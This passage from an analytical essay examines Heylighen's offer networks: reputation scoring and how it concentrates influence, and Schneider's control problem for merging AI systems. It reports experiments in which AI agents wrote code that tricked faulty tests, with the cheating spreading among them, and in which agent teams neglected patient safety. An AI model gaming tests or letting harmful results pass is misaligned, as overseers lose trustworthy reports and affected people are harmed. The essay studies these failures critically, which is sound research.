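Weinbaum suggested that the system might use fewer dimensions of value as coordination became more complex, though he called this "hand waving". If the largest projects ended up with only one dimension, it would be much like money.

The problem is harder because the laboratory's staff need food and housing for years before there is any vaccine to give in return. In a market economy, wages and loans support them in the meantime. An offer network could record promises instead, and people already support crowdfunded projects long before they are finished. But backers usually contribute money, which the project can spend on whatever it turns out to need. A laboratory that relied on thousands of pledges of particular goods would have to predict its needs years ahead.

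The network could leave such planning to firms, which already coordinate much of their work without buying and selling between departments. It would then match only what firms exchange with one another and with the public. This is more realistic, but firms use money budgets to choose between projects and would need another way to compare them.

### Efficiency and abundance

Profit gives firms a reason to produce more cheaply. In *Offer Networks Implicitly Encourage Optimization and Automation*, Zarathustra Goertzel argues that offer networks would encourage efficient production at least as well, because efficiency would be part of the matching system. He writes that if one offer can satisfy eight requests, it would be bad design to pair each request with a separate provider.

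This is a good argument about offers that already exist, but somebody first has to build the machine that lets one provider serve eight people. The provider has much the same motive as an entrepreneur if all eight give something in return, but if the service is a gift, reputation has to be a strong enough motive.

Goertzel, Goertzel and Goertzel (2017), in *The global brain and the emerging economy of abundance*, give offer networks a smaller role. They contrast an economy managed by an AI "Nanny" with mutualism, an economy based on voluntary cooperation. Under mutualism, offer networks help people with similar interests and complementary abilities organise joint projects. A separate system, Open Production Networks, would show consumers the exchanges behind a product so that they could weigh ethics when buying it, and blockchains could support transparent currencies. They expect growing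 affluence to make people less preoccupied with economic gain, but the economy they describe still includes money.

Money also remains part of Heylighen's system for a long time. He writes that it is "likely to co-exist" with other currencies and resources inside the network, which can benefit from money's flexibility while the system develops. He doubts that capitalism will disappear in the foreseeable future, although he expects it to become marginal. The later software project combined monetary and non-monetary exchange more openly. SingularityNET describes "not-only-monetary" exchanges that keep the advantages of money and can include a payment as one of their inputs.

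Once people can use money in the network, money provides the slack that gifts were meant to. Gifts and loops then have to compete with money, and they are most likely to succeed where people cannot pay or would rather not, as with information, spare household goods and favours between neighbours. A network for these things would be useful, especially to people with little cash. Heylighen's larger claim, that offer networks could coordinate a whole economy without money, depends mainly on the forecast of abundance. While goods remain scarce, the most plausible ways to make this work are to give people a score they can spend or to state needs in a form that software can add up, and both bring back a common measure of value.

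## Would the network be a superintelligence, and who would steer it?

Heylighen regards the offer network, together with everyone who uses it, as a mind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Society already fits his definition of a mind as a system that gathers information, judges it and acts.
2. A mind is more intelligent the better it finds actions that lead from its present situation to the one it wants. In a society, this means matching offers with needs.
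3. An offer network would match them far better than word of mouth or separate websites do, and it would learn by strengthening the rules that worked.
4. A society with such a network would therefore become more and more intelligent, until it was "able to solve all problems confronting humanity".

The definition of a mind is so broad that an ordinary market economy meets it, so we can't infer much about what a society can do from calling it a mind. The claim about matching is more important and partly right. After an earthquake, food, trucks and volunteers may all be within a day's drive while nobody knows which village needs what, so better information would help nearly as much as extra supplies. Heylighen points to crowdsourced maps of such needs as an early success.

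But matching only combines things that somebody already knows how to do. If the need is "? → cure for Alzheimer's disease", the software can find laboratories and volunteers for trials, but no rule in the database ends in a cure. Heylighen's partial answer is that the network would vary and recombine its successful rules, test the results and keep the best. Computer scientists use such methods, but most new combinations fail, and testing a drug takes years.

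Some newer evidence supports Heylighen. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) credits OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, to a large number of AI agents working together. Groups of agents can evidently discover things that nobody knew. But these agents worked for one company on a problem in mathematics, where it is clear what counts as an answer. Many of the problems on Heylighen's list are different. For example, people already know many ways to reduce pollution but disagree about who should pay.

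### A global brain or a single AI

Most writing about superintelligence concerns a single AI system. Schneider (2024) calls this the "Standard View" in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*. On this view, an AI reaches human ability and then improves itself until it far exceeds us, and we may have only one chance to make sure it shares our values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues on such grounds that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and needs heavy regulation, as Goertzel (2015) recounts in his review essay *Superintelligence*.

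In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) instead expects superhuman intelligence to be spread across all people and artefacts. He thinks its abilities will be so great that a "pragmatic version" of the traditional attributes of God describes them best. He expects it to know everything needed to solve our problems, be available everywhere, provide any product at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He predicted this would happen within a few decades. In *Global Brain*, Last (2020) still describes a distributed superintelligence in similar terms.

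The abstract of a talk that Heylighen gave in Vienna in 2015, *The Global Brain*, lists "superintelligent robots" among the subjects of "endless gloom-and-doom predictions". He thought these predictions neglected both the promises and the limitations of self-organisation. He did see dangers, and Heylighen names four as the most important:

- failures that cascade through a highly connected world
- "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality
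- the loss of human abilities through a passive lifestyle
- a conservative backlash against rapid change

The first two have aged well, but none of the four is an AI that pursues goals of its own.

The design gives some reason for his optimism, because the network's goals would be the needs that its users enter, but those users include machines. Heylighen doubts that artificial agents would last long in a complex environment without some built-in "survival instinct". An AI with such an instinct would need computing power and electricity, and the network would try to supply them as it would for any other user. He adds that artificial agents may lack the autonomy of true minds. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2017, because AI agents now write software and manage budgets with little supervision.

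A global brain could also contain a single dominant AI. If one company's system did most of the matching, most of the network's intelligence would be in that system, however many people were connected to it.

### Steering by reputation

Heylighen would use reputation to prevent harm as well as to encourage giving. A community could list clean air or biodiversity as a need, and the software would track how much each agent helped to meet it. A firm that polluted a river would lose reputation, and with it some of its ability to get what it wants. He notes that this already happens to some degree when firms that destroy rainforest lose customers after groups such as Greenpeace publicise it.

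Heylighen expects the network to take over this monitoring. No state, charity or international body would have authority over the network to decide what benefits society, because they would all have reputation scores like everyone else. This is attractive for problems such as global warming, because a firm's score could still apply outside a government's jurisdiction.

Each agent's global score would combine everyone's judgements of it, weighted by the reputation of the judges. Heylighen suggests an equivalent of PageRank, the algorithm with which Google first ranked web pages. In its standard form, adapted to agents, the score of agent i is

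rᵢ = (1 − d)/N + d × Σⱼ rⱼwⱼᵢ

Here N is the number of agents, and wⱼᵢ is the share of agent j's endorsements that go to agent i. The first term gives every agent the same small amount, and the second passes on reputation through endorsements. The number d, usually 0.85, sets the balance between the two terms. A computer starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

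Heylighen believes the result would be more balanced and harder to corrupt than the judgement of any central authority. It would have some resistance to fraud, because an account that nobody endorses has a score of 0.15/N, so its opinion counts 15% as much as the average.

However, the same weighting can concentrate influence. Suppose a tenth of the agents endorse only one another, while the other nine tenths give this group a fifth of their endorsements. If every endorsement counted equally, the group would receive 28% of them. Under PageRank, the share of reputation held by everyone else, B, satisfies

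B = 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.8 × B

This gives B ≈ 0.42, so the small group holds 58% of all reputation and can outvote everyone else on what counts as harm. Its average member has about twelve times as much say as an average outsider. This is much like the "rich getting richer" effect that Heylighen blames on money.

A lower d weakens the effect, and at 0.5 the group holds only 25%. But someone has to choose d, and whoever does has much of the power of the independent authority Heylighen wanted to do without.

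PageRank also has no way to record disapproval, since a link can only add to a page's score. An offer network would need negative judgements to penalise harm. If it also weighted these by reputation, complaints from people with low scores would count for little. The poorest neighbours of a polluting factory might have low scores because they have had little to offer. Heylighen objected that markets ignore people who cannot pay, and this system could ignore many of the same people.

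Conflicts of value are even harder to resolve. Most people may think a slaughterhouse owner does useful work, while some think the owner does grave harm, and more information may not settle the disagreement. The software could still calculate a score, but the score would mainly reflect which side had more reputation. Campaigners who gave low ratings to most farmers would probably become unpopular, much as opponents of slavery once were, and so get low ratings in return and lose influence over later decisions.

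Democracies reduce this problem by giving adults equal votes and letting courts protect unpopular people. A court can also forbid a dangerous act in advance, whereas a reputation score falls only after someone notices the harm. Governments often do these things badly, but Heylighen does not explain what would do them instead.

### Schneider's control problem

Schneider also thinks that people are becoming parts of a global brain, through their phones and social media accounts and perhaps one day through brain implants. But she expects it to grow out of commercial products, such as Google's search, email and maps, as companies link them with increasingly capable AI. Schneider calls such a system "leashed in" if an organisation keeps it under control. But it might instead become autonomous and develop goals that its owners neither chose nor understand.

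This leads to what Schneider calls the AI Megasystem Control Problem. Rival organisations build AI services separately, and the services may combine into larger systems that behave in ways nobody planned. Each company tests and corrects its own products, which she compares to studying a single bird to explain the behaviour of a flock. No company or government has authority over the whole. It may even be hard to say where such a system begins and ends, because one app can serve several networks at once.

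Heylighen welcomes the absence of a central controller, but Schneider thinks it means that nobody may be able to correct the system when it goes wrong. Her evidence is fairly thin. One of her main examples is an OpenAI simulation of hide-and-seek in which teams of AI players learned to stockpile objects, and this is very different from commercial services merging across the Internet.

Schneider writes that the older global brain view, for which she cites Heylighen and Goertzel, "tends to be utopian". In her view, its proponents did not anticipate social media bubbles or the difficulty of aligning AI (making it pursue the goals people intend). Her criticism seems right about alignment but is a little unfair about bubbles, since Heylighen's idea of psychological parasites is similar.

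An offer network with public rules and a public database would be easier to inspect than the proprietary systems that worry her. It would also give AI services from rival organisations many more ways to interact. Openness might therefore help people notice a problem without giving anyone the power to fix it.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have recently measured how groups of AI agents behave. None of their experiments tested an offer network, but several are relevant to whether good coordination emerges by itself.

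The closest to Heylighen's setting is the study by Paliskara and colleagues, in which different users' agents share a limited resource. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five models. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and all the agents drew on a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. In another, agents tried to get urgent patients into a fully booked clinic. The study compared these teams, whose members could send one another messages, with a single agent that served all the users. The results for Claude Opus 5 were typical:

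| Task (score) | Separate agents | One agent for all | Separate agents with added rules or a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget (% of best possible value) | 30 | 64 | Better than one agent with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Merging code before a deadline (% of best possible value) | 81 | 92 | 97 |
| Booking urgent patients (% booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked) | 70.5 | 84.3 | 95.3 |

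Larger teams often did worse because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything to manage the computing budget fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In a fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips. They nearly always sent their user's special request to the agent making the booking, but that agent often booked before reading it.

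This counts against the idea that agents will organise themselves well once they can communicate. It counts less strongly against an offer network, whose matching software would do some of the single agent's work. The last column supports Heylighen's faith in protocols. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues improved results by giving every agent the same few instructions, such as to book the patient before ending the call. But the researchers knew what a good outcome was and wrote the instructions to produce it, while the users of a world economy would first have to agree on what a good outcome is.

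Agents may also coordinate badly because they think alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents could finish all their jobs only if at least six chose one resource and at least two chose another. When each agent in a group saw a different arbitrary number, their choices varied more, and 9 of 24 groups finished all their jobs. Heylighen expects diversity to make an offer network resilient, but a network in which millions of people use copies of the same model may be much less diverse than one would expect from the number of users.

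In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents that share a goal. They asked either a single agent or a team of a manager and eight programmers to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. When the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with the teams' software than with the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents using the same model was only 3 points.

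Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete system less often and were less likely to try to fix a harmful result when they found one. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system.

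An exchange loop could easily have the same weakness. Each member checks that they get what they asked for, but nobody is responsible for checking how the whole loop affects outsiders. Heylighen relies on everyone's ratings to catch such harm, but the remedy that worked in this case was closer to the independent authority he expects to disappear.

Ratings also depend on the system recognising good work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could report the fault or break the rules by writing code that tricked the test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

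Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Three rounds after cheating began to spread, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

An offer network would strengthen rules that appear to work, so if the software accepted a fake delivery, other agents could learn to fake theirs. The effect of the warnings is more encouraging for Heylighen because it shows that ordinary participants can do some of the policing. They would need a reason to warn others, and the others would have to see the warning in time.

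In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Arizona State University tested how well AI agents could match customers with businesses in a simulated market with money. Agents for up to 100 customers searched among up to 300 businesses, whose own agents answered questions and made offers. When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search they did worse, though most still beat choosing the cheapest business with the right items on its menu.

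Heylighen expects matching to become easier as the network gains people and offers. In this market, however, longer lists of search results made the outcome worse. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as good quality did. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well choose better.

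The search results affected these customers so much that whoever ranked the results had considerable power over the market. Whoever controlled an offer network's matching software would have similar power, even if no government oversaw the network. Letting people choose between independent matching services, as the Web of Needs proposed, would limit that power, provided users could tell which ones served them well.
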